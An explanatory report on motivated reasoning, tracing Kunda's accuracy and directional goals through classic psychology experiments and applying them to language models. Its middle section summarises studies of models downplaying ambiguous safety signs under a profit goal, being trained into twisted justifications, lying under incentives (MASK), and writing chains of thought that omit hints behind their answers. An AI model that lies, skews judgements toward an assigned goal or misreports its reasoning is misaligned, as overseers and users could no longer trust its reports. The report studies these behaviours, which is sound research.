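# Accuracy Goals and Directional Goals: Motivated Reasoning in People and Language Models

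## What are accuracy goals and directional goals?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants to reach it. A typical example is a smoker who finds many faults in a study linking cigarettes to cancer but would have accepted the same methods in a study of something else. Psychologists have argued on and off for decades about whether this happens, how it happens, and whether anyone can show that the wish caused the bias. More recently, researchers have begun to apply the term to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can also write plausible reasons for a suspiciously convenient conclusion. Whether the term applies to language models depends on what exactly it means for people.

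The standard account comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and divides motives into two kinds. An accuracy goal is a motive to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, while a directional goal is a motive to reach one particular conclusion. She used "motivated reasoning" for the effects of both, but from here on this report uses it only for reasoning that a directional goal biases.

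Suppose a student is deciding whether she is good enough to do a doctorate. With an accuracy goal, she reviews her whole transcript, including the statistics course she had to repeat, and perhaps asks how people with similar grades have fared. With a directional goal, she wants the answer to be yes, so her good marks and a professor's kind remark come to mind first, and the repeated course comes to mind late or not at all. She may also come up with a theory about why stubborn people like her finish doctorates. Kunda's sketch of a similar case includes both selective recall of past successes and new theories about how one's traits lead to success. A directional goal doesn't make a conclusion false, and either goal may well lead her to yes, so her conclusion alone doesn't show which goal she had.

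The student can have both goals at once, since she wants a yes but also has good reason not to fool herself about several years of her life. To strengthen only the accuracy goal, experimenters make a wrong judgement more consequential while keeping every conclusion equally attractive. This makes people more careful and removes some biases, but not all. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins place accuracy in a wider class of "nondirectional" motives. That class also includes the desire for a clear, quick decision, whatever the decision is, which is different from wanting to be right.

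### The dispute over wishes and expectations

Early psychologists mostly assumed that wishes affect belief. Molden and Higgins trace the idea from Freud's clinical writing through social psychology to the study of perception. Cognitive psychology, which rose in the 1960s and 1970s, treated the mind as an imperfect processor of information. Critics, including Miller and Ross in 1975 and Nisbett and Ross in 1980, argued that such a processor, even without wishes, could have produced every result that psychologists had attributed to wishes.

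Much of the argument was about the self-serving bias, people's habit of taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. If the student fails an exam and concludes that it was unfair, the motivational reading is that she is protecting her self-regard. The cognitive reading is that she expected to pass, because she had studied and had passed nearly every exam before this one, so something odd about the exam may be a better explanation than a sudden loss of ability. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) describes several such cognitive routes and adds that people often accept the first logical explanation that occurs to them and stop looking. On the purely cognitive view, the student reasons from her prior beliefs, meaning what she thought likely before she got the result, and the flattering conclusion is a by-product.

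The critics then appealed to parsimony. Everyone already accepted that people have expectations and search imperfectly. The critics said nobody had independent evidence of a motivational process, so psychologists didn't need to assume one. By the early 1980s, some theorists had decided that nobody could settle the matter, at least with studies of how people explain successes and failures. What Molden and Higgins call an "uneasy armistice" followed.

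Anderson and Slusher (1986) combined the two rival accounts in a two-stage model: the motive influences which stored knowledge a person brings to the problem, and the person then uses that knowledge to pick an explanation. Kunda extended this kind of idea to reasoning in general, proposing that motives work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference people use. An accuracy goal makes people more likely to use the ones they consider most appropriate, while a directional goal makes them more likely to use the ones they think will yield the conclusion they want. The student selects a rule in this way if she dismisses her failed exam because a single exam is a small sample, but doesn't apply the same rule to the single exam she did brilliantly in.

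Roughly, a person who wants to reach a particular conclusion searches her memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combines them into new beliefs. If the resulting case looks good enough to persuade "a dispassionate observer", she draws the conclusion. If not, she doesn't, and may have to accept an unwelcome one. This requirement, called the plausibility constraint, distinguishes the theory from one of plain wishful thinking, which would involve no reasoning. People who reason this way feel objective partly because they did consult evidence that supported their conclusion. They don't realize that they would have recalled different evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion.

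Kunda also argued that parsimony now favored the motivational account. By 1990, she argued, there was independent evidence for motivational processes, notably from experiments in which people changed their attitudes only when they were physiologically aroused. One such process could explain many findings, while the cognitive account needed a new assumption about prior beliefs for each. This seems right as an argument about the whole literature, but it doesn't establish which account is correct for any given study. Kunda also conceded a good deal to the cognitive account. She wrote that a motive might merely lead people to ask themselves a slanted question, such as "Am I extraverted?", which they then answer through their ordinary habit of looking for confirming instances. In that case, people would reach wished-for and expected conclusions by the same process, and many of the distinctions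 between motivation and cognition would no longer hold. She left open whether motives do anything more. Shepperd and colleagues report that researchers have since come to regard the choice between the two accounts as a false dichotomy.

Kunda also set aside the "thorny issue" of how motives are represented, which matters more for machines. She explains at length how motives affect reasoning but says very little about what a motive is. This leaves open whether a system without feelings could have a functional analogue of motivated reasoning, meaning a process that plays the same causal role regardless of what it is made of or whether anyone feels it. Someone who thinks bodily arousal is essential to a wish will say no, but Kunda suspected that arousal is only one of several cues that can trigger the process.

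### Where a goal could sit in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The network's basic operation is narrow. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

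The software around the network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text that a company or user supplies is called the prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text the network can take in at once, including both the prompt and the model's own output. Because the model's early sentences become part of its input, a one-sided start can push later sentences further in the same direction.

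The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which the weights get their values. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. For a language model, much of this material is text written by people, which is full of motivated reasoning, such as legal briefs, excuses, and partisan columns. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce convincing motivated reasoning without having anything that works like a wish, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model has such a thing.

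Developers then refine the model in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards some kinds of output and penalizes others, making the rewarded kinds more likely. The reward may depend on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, which improves results on hard problems. The rewards used in training don't establish what goals, if any, the trained model has, even though a reward for correct answers resembles an accuracy goal and a reward for approval resembles a push towards sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

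A model's goal could come from its prompt or its weights. An assigned goal is one that somebody writes into the prompt. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) cast models as a financial operations assistant at a fictional manufacturer and, in some conditions, told them that their primary objective was to maximize profitability. The models then read company documents containing ambiguous signs of a safety problem. The prompt did not tell them to play down risks, and deleting the sentence about profit would remove the assigned goal.

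An assigned goal is directional only if it favours one conclusion over another in the case at hand. Profit is not clearly a directional goal here, because it favours silence if an investigation is expensive and raising the alarm if an accident would cost more. Some of the models' responses included the latter argument for raising the alarm.

A prompt can also try to give a model an accuracy goal. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tests models with the manipulations that experimenters use on people. To encourage accuracy, experimenters ask participants to consider information evenhandedly or warn them that they will have to justify their opinions later. To encourage a direction, they mention which party leaders or experts approve of a policy. The warning presumably works on people because they can imagine the awkward conversation. A model given the same warning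 faces no such conversation, and may produce a justification on request without ever having had a stake in it.

A trained-in goal is a tendency towards certain conclusions that training has left in a model and that appears without any cue in the prompt. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately created such goals in a small model using reinforcement learning. The model had to recommend either an immediate payoff or a larger, later one, and they rewarded it for choosing the immediate payoff in one run and the later one in another. They did the same with safe and risky options. They then added principles to the prompt that favoured the opposite choice. As training went on, the models followed those principles less and wrote more justifications that twisted them to fit. "Goal" is a generous word for this tendency, which might be closer to a habit, or to a prior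 belief that immediate payoffs are better. These possibilities are hard to separate, for much the same reason as in 1975.

### Lying, obeying and misreporting

Someone who lies misstates what they believe without changing the belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure this in language models by comparing what a model states with what it believes. A lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that a listener accept it. An inaccurate belief is one that differs from the truth. To find the model's belief, they ask about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, several times in neutral terms. To get the statement, they raise the same fact in a situation that gives the model an incentive to misstate it. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, changes the belief itself. The reasoner then states that belief sincerely,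 and so is honest even when wrong.

This scheme has trouble with assigned goals. If a goal in the prompt really has changed what a model concludes, asking again in a neutral prompt removes the goal, the old answer returns, and the change looks like a lie. Ren and colleagues are partly protected from this error because they avoided prompts with new evidence that might change the model's mind, and because models acknowledged in self-reports that they had lied. The problem is harder with ambiguous material, like the safety documents in the profit experiment. A better test there would ask for the model's belief while the goal is still in place and the model has nothing to gain from a false answer.

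Following instructions can also be mistaken for motivated reasoning. A model told to write the best case for a factory's safety is doing its job when it writes one, as a defence lawyer does. Motivated reasoning requires a task that calls for a judgement and a goal that biases that judgement. Some cases are harder to classify. A model told to maximize profit may treat the instruction as guidance on how much doubt to tolerate before raising an alarm, as a sensible employee might. It would then report less, but its beliefs would be the same as without the instruction. This explanation is less plausible for Howe and Carroll's trained models, because their tendency ran against the instructions they were given.

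A chain of thought can also misreport what caused the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint, which is text that points to one answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question and then gets it again with a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option but its chain of thought never mentions the professor, researchers commonly judge the chain unfaithful. The paper argues, however, that a chain of thought can omit the hint and still be faithful. The result also depends on which text researchers check. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its final answers, according to a keyword count that gives only a rough measure.

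None of this requires a motive. A model may reasonably treat a professor's opinion as evidence but fail to say so. Conversely, Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought could faithfully record reasoning that is itself motivated. For example, the model with a trained preference for quick payoffs may write that the future is uncertain and that money is useful now. If those thoughts lead to its answer, the record is accurate, even though the preference biased which thoughts came up.

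Rationalization, giving reasons for a conclusion that something else has fixed, is closer to motivated reasoning, but the plausibility constraint distinguishes the two. In Kunda's account, a student who could find no reasons for a conclusion would have to give it up, whereas a pure rationalizer would keep it anyway.

Her account therefore sets three conditions for motivated reasoning in a language model. First, the model must have a goal that favours one conclusion, so that reversing the goal while the evidence stays fixed reverses the lean in its answers. Second, it must need a plausible justification, so that the lean shrinks when the evidence can't support a plausible case. Third, before it settles on an answer, it must search selectively for evidence, recalling, citing or opening different material under one goal than it would under the opposite one. A model could meet any of these conditions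 without the others, and a prompt that tells it which side to take will often produce the lean on its own.

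## How do directional goals change what people recall and accept?

Kunda based her account on experiments that mostly tested one step each: searching memory, forming new beliefs, choosing rules, or examining unwelcome evidence more strictly. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Kunda thought it clear that wishes affect conclusions, but she described the case for her particular mechanism as "by no means ironclad".

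To test these effects, an experimenter has to find people who want a particular answer or make them want one. People who already want different answers, such as smokers and non-smokers, are easy to recruit, but they usually also hold different beliefs. A cleaner method is to divide people at random and make a different answer attractive to each group.

### Searching memory

Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) used invented articles to give people a reason to see themselves as introverted or extraverted. Some participants read that introverts have more academic and professional success, and others read that extraverts do. The researchers then asked participants to recall behaviour that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Those who had read that introverts are more successful were more likely to begin with an introverted memory, such as a weekend alone with a book, and they listed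 more such memories overall. Another study timed how long people took to produce each kind of memory. People given a reason to see themselves as introverts produced introverted memories faster, and extraverted memories more slowly, than people given a reason to see themselves as extraverts.

The researchers assigned the articles at random, so the two groups should have had similar pasts. Kunda considered other explanations for why the groups remembered different parts of their pasts. Participants might have listed flattering memories to make a good impression, but that doesn't explain the timing results well, because people have little control over such small differences in speed. Emotion might have slowed some responses, but that doesn't explain why people listed more memories of one kind. In most of these studies, the researchers asked for memories before self-ratings, so participants weren't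 defending a rating they had already given.

A later experiment may show the same effect in word recognition, which people control even less. Sinclair and Kunda (1999) had a Black doctor praise or criticize participants, then measured how quickly the participants recognized words on a screen. As Molden and Higgins describe it, people whom the doctor had praised recognized words related to doctors faster than usual and words related to African Americans more slowly. Criticism produced the reverse. Participants apparently brought to mind whichever category made the feedback easier to accept or dismiss.

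Memory can also change to suit a preference. McDonald and Hirt (1997) showed people a video of a student who came across as either likeable or unlikeable, told them his midterm scores, and later revealed his final exam results. People who liked him remembered some of the midterm scores as lower than they were, which made the finals look like progress, while people who disliked him remembered some as higher, which made the finals look like decline. This is stronger evidence of distortion than a list of personal memories, because the researchers knew the true scores.

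It is less clear how much the wish itself contributes to these effects. Sanitioso (1989) asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. The people asked about extraversion recalled more extraverted things about themselves and judged themselves more extraverted, although nobody had told them which trait was better. An article praising introversion may therefore do little more than prompt the slanted question that Kunda described. People then answer that question by looking for cases that fit, as they do in Peter Wason's task of guessing the rule behind a series of numbers.

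### Building beliefs and choosing rules

Sometimes people have no memories that support the conclusion they want. Klein and Kunda (1989) told participants that they would play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. Everyone then saw him get a perfect score on a sample of questions. People who expected him as an opponent judged him worse at history than people who expected him as a partner. They also thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck played a larger role, either of which would make a perfect score less impressive.

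Kunda interprets these answers as beliefs that participants built to justify their verdict on the man. That seems plausible, since people rarely have settled views about the trivia skills of the average student. But a participant could have given the same answers if she had first decided that her opponent was overrated and found the reasons afterwards, which would be rationalization. A difference between two groups in their beliefs about luck can't show whether the verdict or the beliefs came first.

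The evidence that people choose convenient rules of inference comes from a well-known puzzle about taxis. A city has two cab companies, Green with 85% of the cabs and Blue with 15%. A cab hits someone and drives off at night, and a witness identifies it as blue. Tests show that the witness gets colours right 80% of the time in such conditions. The chance that the cab was blue depends on both the witness's reliability and the share of blue cabs, which statisticians call the base rate:

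P(blue, given that the witness says blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The first product is the chance that the cab is blue and the witness identifies it correctly. The second is the chance that the cab is green and the witness mistakes it for blue. Green cabs are so common that the second product is larger. Most people answer above 50%, and some above 80%, according to Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019). They rely mostly on the witness and neglect the base rate.

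Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a version in which the witness says that the cab was green. They asked some participants to answer as though they were the green company's lawyer. These participants did use the base rate, and when green cabs were rare they thought it considerably less likely that the cab was green. They had apparently found a correct rule of probability that most people overlook and that helped their client.

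It is harder to say whether participants looked for the base rate because it helped their side. If 85% of the cabs had been green, the probability that the cab was green would have been 0.68 / 0.71, or about 96%, and a partisan lawyer would have done better to ignore the base rate and question the witness's eyesight. Kunda points out that the results don't show whether lawyers in that position would also have used the base rate. If they would have, the role may just have made people think harder. The participants also may not have wanted a particular answer. They had no real client and lost nothing if the green company was guilty, so their goal was more like one assigned in a model's prompt than a smoker's hope that cigarettes are safe.

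A related experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda has a similar weakness. Participants decided how many athletic contests they would need to watch before predicting a season's final rankings. The researchers led some of them to expect that watching would take a lot of effort. Only these participants endorsed the rule that several contests predict better than one, which seems backwards because they wanted to watch as few as possible. Kunda argues that if accuracy rises steeply with each extra contest, a small number will be enough. That could be right, but the result would have fitted the theory just as well if they had rejected the rule and decided that one contest was enough.

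Kunda says a better experiment would need to show that people with the same goal use a rule when it helps them and drop it when it hurts, or that people with opposite goals use different rules of equal complexity. Neither of these experiments did that, so the claim that goals affect which rules people use is one of the less well supported parts of her account.

### Tougher checks on unwelcome evidence

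Psychologists have much better evidence that people are stricter with findings they dislike. In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

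The students saw each result on a card first. They then read a description of the method together with criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had carried out the study on a scale from −8 to 8. Decades later, Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave an updated version of the same materials to 118 people online, 50 of them supporters of capital punishment and 68 opponents. The average ratings were:

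| | Lord and colleagues: supporters | Lord and colleagues: opponents | Guess and Coppock: supporters | Guess and Coppock: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it, by between about two and three points in both experiments. The students raised reasonable objections, such as a small sample or a failure to control for other causes of crime, but they raised them more readily against the study that contradicted their view. Students who believed that the death penalty deters crime, without wanting that to be true, might have given the same ratings, which is a serious objection to this experiment in particular.

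After seeing only a study's result, students on both sides tended to move in the direction it supported. Opponents who saw a result indicating that the death penalty deters murder reported shifting 0.4 points towards capital punishment. After reading the study's details and criticisms of it, they reported having moved 0.9 points away from capital punishment. Kunda takes this as a sign that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise accept it. However, the researchers supplied the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show that the students would have found any on their own.

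B. R. Sherman and Kunda (1989) came closer to testing that. They gave people a detailed report of a study that linked caffeine to a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that it slowed the disease down. Heavy coffee drinkers had reason to dislike the first version, and people who drank little had reason to dislike the second. Readers given the unwelcome version listed fewer methodological strengths when asked for them. They also rated particular features of the study lower, including the prestige of the research institution. Edwards and Smith (1996) found a similar pattern with arguments. People spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

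Lord and colleagues are even better known for claiming that mixed evidence moves people with opposing views further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern when they analysed their own data in the same way. They argue, though, that the original experiment couldn't support the claim, because it had no control group and every student read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly varied how many studies of each kind people read, both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction the evidence supported.

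One problem is that Lord and colleagues asked students to report how much their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock note that replications that compared attitudes measured before and after found no polarization. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that polarization does happen, but not often. Later studies have therefore replicated the harsher ratings but mostly not the polarization. These findings are compatible because a person can think poorly of a study and still change her mind a little after reading it.

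Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied when people decide they have seen enough evidence. In one experiment, participants turned over cards to learn about a student whose intelligence they had to judge. In the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's retelling, which the blog Decision Science News quotes, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say.

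In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, which was good news for people who thought a change meant they were ill and bad news for those who thought it meant they were healthy. The people with bad news waited longer before accepting that the test had finished. Molden and Higgins add that people in these experiments thought of more reasons why an unfavourable result might be unreliable.

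Ditto and colleagues (1998) then varied the test's stated reliability. They told all participants that they had tested positive for a fictitious enzyme, which some believed was good for their health and others believed was bad. They also said the test's false-positive rate (the share of people without the enzyme whom it would wrongly flag) was either 10% or 0.05%. People who thought the enzyme was harmful largely dismissed the less reliable test and trusted the more reliable one only somewhat more. People who thought it was beneficial considered the test highly valid at both rates.

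Much of the bias here came from people who had heard what they wanted and didn't check. Those who got bad news paid at least some attention to the error rate. Checking takes effort, and people became much less critical of unfavourable evidence when the researchers kept them mentally busy with something else. This fits the idea that people reject bad news by working out what might be wrong with it, and is hard to reconcile with a simple refusal to believe it.

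### Why it feels objective

Someone who has waited an extra minute for a test strip and thought of several reasons to doubt the result has done some checking, and her doubts may even be good ones. But she can't easily see that she would have skipped the checking if the result had been better. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, calls the resulting impression an "illusion of objectivity".

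According to Cusimano and Lombrozo, psychologists have long assumed that people are unaware of such biases. Their experiments suggest that this is often wrong when the reasons for the bias are moral. People will endorse a morally desirable claim, and feel justified in believing it, even when they think they lack the evidence for it. Someone might believe that a friend is innocent partly because she feels that friends ought to believe each other. This conflicts with the idea that people must always see themselves as impartial to hold a belief they want. It conflicts less with Kunda's account of health scares and exam results, since few people in those situations would admit to believing something because it is pleasant.

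### The plausibility constraint

The extraversion experiments also suggest a limit on how much directional goals can change people's views of themselves. The students in Kunda and Sanitioso (1989) were mostly extraverted to begin with. Those who learned that introversion helps people succeed rated themselves as less extraverted than other students did, but still as extraverts. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong later selected extraverts and introverts in advance. Both groups shifted towards whichever trait they had just heard praised, but in every condition the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

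Earlier research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs or holding beliefs that conflict, had found similar limits. In an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), participants did a boring task and then told someone that it was enjoyable and exciting. Saying so improved their opinion of the task, but only to 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for people who were not asked to praise it. Likewise, students who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed.

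The plausibility constraint predicts these modest shifts, but so do other theories. Kunda concedes that people might be compromising between wanting to change their view and wanting to keep it. A more telling experiment would hold what people want constant and vary how much material they have for justifying it.

People tend to think they are above average, and Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that this tendency is stronger for vague traits, such as sensitivity, than for clear ones. Almost anyone can be above average in sensitivity if she gets to decide what it means. One person may think of her tact and another of crying at films. People rated themselves less favourably when the researchers made them use a specific definition. They presumably wanted to look good just as much, but had less room to justify a high rating.

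Research on how people judge someone they are about to meet suggests the same. In several experiments, people liked someone more when they had a stake in the coming encounter, such as a date or a shared task, apparently because they wanted it to go well. Omoto and Borgida (1988) did not find this effect among white men who expected to date a white woman. Kunda suggests that the men had too little information about the woman. They knew her preferences in things like food and colours, whereas participants in an earlier experiment had watched their prospective date take part in a discussion. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the work on vague traits.

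In a more everyday case, Gilovich (1983) drew sports fans' attention to a fluke that might have decided a game. Fans of the losing team then regained their confidence that the team would win a rematch. Without a fluke, they lost some of their faith in the team, which suggests they were willing to explain a loss away only when they had something to blame. Gilovich didn't assign people to teams, so fans of the two sides may have had different beliefs about them from the start.

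The constraint also allows people to be biased while still attending to the quality of evidence. In Sherman and Kunda's caffeine experiment, readers for whom the findings were bad news rated the strong parts of the study above the weak ones, but rated the strong parts lower than other readers did. Similarly, Martire et al. (2020) analysed data from seven studies and found that high-quality evidence persuaded people more than low-quality evidence did, whether or not they already endorsed the claim, although endorsers were more persuaded overall. So people who respond to the quality of an argument may still be biased. To detect the bias, researchers have to show the same argument to people with opposite goals and compare their reactions.

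### Choosing what to read

A person can also protect a conclusion by avoiding evidence against it. Psychologists call this selective exposure, and they have measured it more thoroughly than any other form of selective evidence search. In a typical experiment, a participant states an opinion or makes a decision, such as a verdict in a mock trial. The researcher then offers a list of articles, half supporting that position and half opposing it, and counts how many of each the participant chooses. In an early study, Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more for a child's development, then let them choose a speech to hear. The large majority chose the speech that agreed with them.

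A 1965 review found that laboratory experiments were as likely to contradict as to support the idea that people prefer agreeable information. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found an average preference for agreeable information of d = 0.36, which they call moderate. The statistic d gives the size of a difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much scores vary.

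It is easier to picture as odds. For studies that reported choices, Hart and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the odds and divided it by 1.81 to get an effect size. Reversing that calculation gives:

odds = e^(0.36 × 1.81) ≈ 1.92

*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* also expresses the result as 1.92 supporting items for each opposing one, or about one opposing item in every three. Dolores Albarracín gave roughly this figure to the Illinois News Bureau and described it as good news. People favour their own side, but they are far from shutting out opposing information.

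Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable information varied considerably around the average. It was stronger when the issue touched on people's values, when they held their view with conviction, and when they were closed-minded by temperament. It was weaker when the available information was poor, perhaps because a bad argument for the other side isn't much of a threat. It was also weaker when people had just received support for their view. In one 1965 experiment, people whose view had just received support strongly preferred to read the other side (d = −1.50), while those who had faced the strongest challenge preferred their own side (d = 1.04).

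Overall, people who were more confident in their view showed less of the bias, which makes sense if people read their own side to calm doubts. But in two studies by Brechan (2002) that Hart and colleagues included, more confident participants showed more of it. Hart and colleagues warn that confidence and commitment may occur together but have opposite effects on the bias, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either one.

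The preference even reversed when opposing information was useful for a task. Canon (1964) found that people who expected to take part in a debate chose more material from the other side, whereas people who expected to write an essay defending their view chose more from their own. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence of an accuracy goal. But the debaters may have read their opponents' arguments only to rebut them, so their choice doesn't necessarily show that they were open to changing their minds.

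### Taber and Lodge's alternative

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge begin their account of motivated reasoning with a feeling, whereas Kunda begins with a wish. In *The Rationalizing Voter* (2013), they argue that people store a feeling with their memory of each politician, group or issue. The feeling returns automatically when the name comes up, before any deliberate thought, and influences which considerations come to mind next. On this account, when a voter explains why she opposes a policy, most of her reasons follow from a dislike she already had.

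In one of their experiments, the researchers flashed a smiling or frowning cartoon face on a screen, too briefly for participants to notice, and then asked for their thoughts about a political issue. People listed more negative thoughts after frowns. Seeing a frown doesn't give people a stake in immigration policy, so a feeling can apparently bias the search for reasons even when people don't want to reach a particular conclusion. On this view, Kunda's directional goal may not be needed to explain a lot of one-sided thinking.

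Kunda's theory and Taber and Lodge's theory both predict that people will recall convenient facts and judge unwelcome studies more harshly, so the results of Lord and colleagues are consistent with either. The theories differ more over what should happen when people can no longer justify the conclusion they want. Kunda would expect them to give it up, because the conclusion depended on the justification. Taber and Lodge have less reason to expect that, since the feeling came before the justification and can outlast it.

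Several findings favour Kunda here. Guess and Coppock's participants moved towards the evidence even when it went against their initial position. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist who started out with Lodge and Taber's model describes being surprised that, in studies of Covid-19 misinformation, beliefs often moved towards the evidence even among sceptical people. The researcher also imagines Lodge and Taber replying that these beliefs weren't worth defending. That reply is reasonable, because people may readily correct an isolated belief about a virus and still defend beliefs tied to their party or religion.

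Guess and Coppock's capital-punishment data show why it matters which belief researchers measure. Among people who started with moderate views, each study supporting deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for their initial views and backgrounds. It raised support for capital punishment by only 0.06 points. Taber and Lodge could argue that people changed their minds about the facts but not their feelings about capital punishment. But the same result would appear among people who support the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it and who never cared much about deterrence.

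## Can a wish be told apart from a prior belief?

A person can judge evidence one-sidedly without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment were harsher on the study that contradicted their views, but they may have found its conclusion unlikely. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a reader who cares only about accuracy should trust a study less when it reports something she thinks is probably false.

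### One-sided judgement without a wish

The taxi calculation in the previous section used Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule also applies to beliefs about how good the evidence is.

Suppose two readers disagree about whether a policy reduces crime. The first thinks the probability that it does is 0.8, and the second thinks it is 0.2. Both then see a study that supports the claim. They know that reliable studies are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones are right 50% of the time. Before seeing the result, both thought this study was equally likely to be either kind.

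For the first reader, a reliable study could support the claim because the claim is true and the study got it right, or because the claim is false and the study got it wrong:

P(support, given reliable) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An unreliable study supports the claim half the time, whatever the truth is. Because the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, the first reader's new estimate is:

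P(reliable, given support) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

For the second reader, the first figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the estimate is 0.26 / 0.76 ≈ 0.34. One reader now thinks the study is probably sound and the other thinks it is probably worthless, though neither wants a particular answer. If the study had opposed the claim, their estimates would have been swapped. Each reader trusts a study more when it agrees with her, just as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did.

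The readers should also change their minds about the claim itself. Averaged over both kinds, such a study is right 70% of the time, so its support multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.7 / 0.3. The first reader's probability rises from 0.8 to about 0.90, and the second's from 0.2 to about 0.37. Both move towards the evidence, as Guess and Coppock's participants did. A second, independent study with the opposite result would return both to their original beliefs. In this simple case, prior belief explains the harsh ratings but not the polarization that Lord and colleagues reported.

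The second reader could easily make the mistake of marking the study down to 0.34 and then using that lower figure to decide how much to change her mind. She would end up at about 0.30 instead of 0.37, because she would have counted her doubts about the claim twice. This would look like stubbornness, but she might just be bad at probability. So even a clear departure from Bayes' rule doesn't establish that someone had a wish.

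### Keeping beliefs the same

Much of the older research is open to this objection. In 1965, Kassarjian and Cohen found that the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. Smokers had a motive to doubt the report, but as Kunda points out, they may already have thought smoking was less dangerous than non-smokers did.

Kunda (1987) tried to address this problem with a study of caffeine. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. Men presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine as women, but the article gave them nothing to worry about. If heavy consumers had doubted the article merely because they thought caffeine was harmless, the men who consumed a lot of it should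 have doubted it too. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

The comparison is clever, but the women chose how much coffee they drank. A woman who has had six cups a day for years without falling ill has a little evidence that caffeine doesn't seriously harm women, and neither a man nor a light drinker has that evidence. This explanation seems weak for a disease that develops slowly, but researchers who compare people with different habits can't entirely rule out that those people already held different beliefs. Kunda conceded that studies of how people evaluate scientific evidence are, as a group, vulnerable to this kind of reinterpretation. She argued in their defence that the few researchers who had tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results to those who hadn't.

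Random assignment can separate a wish from a prior belief only if the assignment gives people no relevant information. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt (1985) told people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity, then showed them one study finding that the test was valid and another finding that it wasn't. Those told they had done well thought better of the study supporting the test, and worse of the study against it, than those told they had done badly. Even if researchers assign such scores by coin toss, a person with good reason to think herself sensitive has good reason to doubt a test that gives her a low score, for the same reason that the second reader above doubted the study.

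The experiments in which people expected a man to be their partner or their opponent in a trivia game don't have this flaw. Learning that he would be an opponent gave no information about how much history he knew, so the two groups had different wishes about him but no reason to hold different beliefs. Kunda thought that no purely cognitive account could explain the results of experiments of this type.

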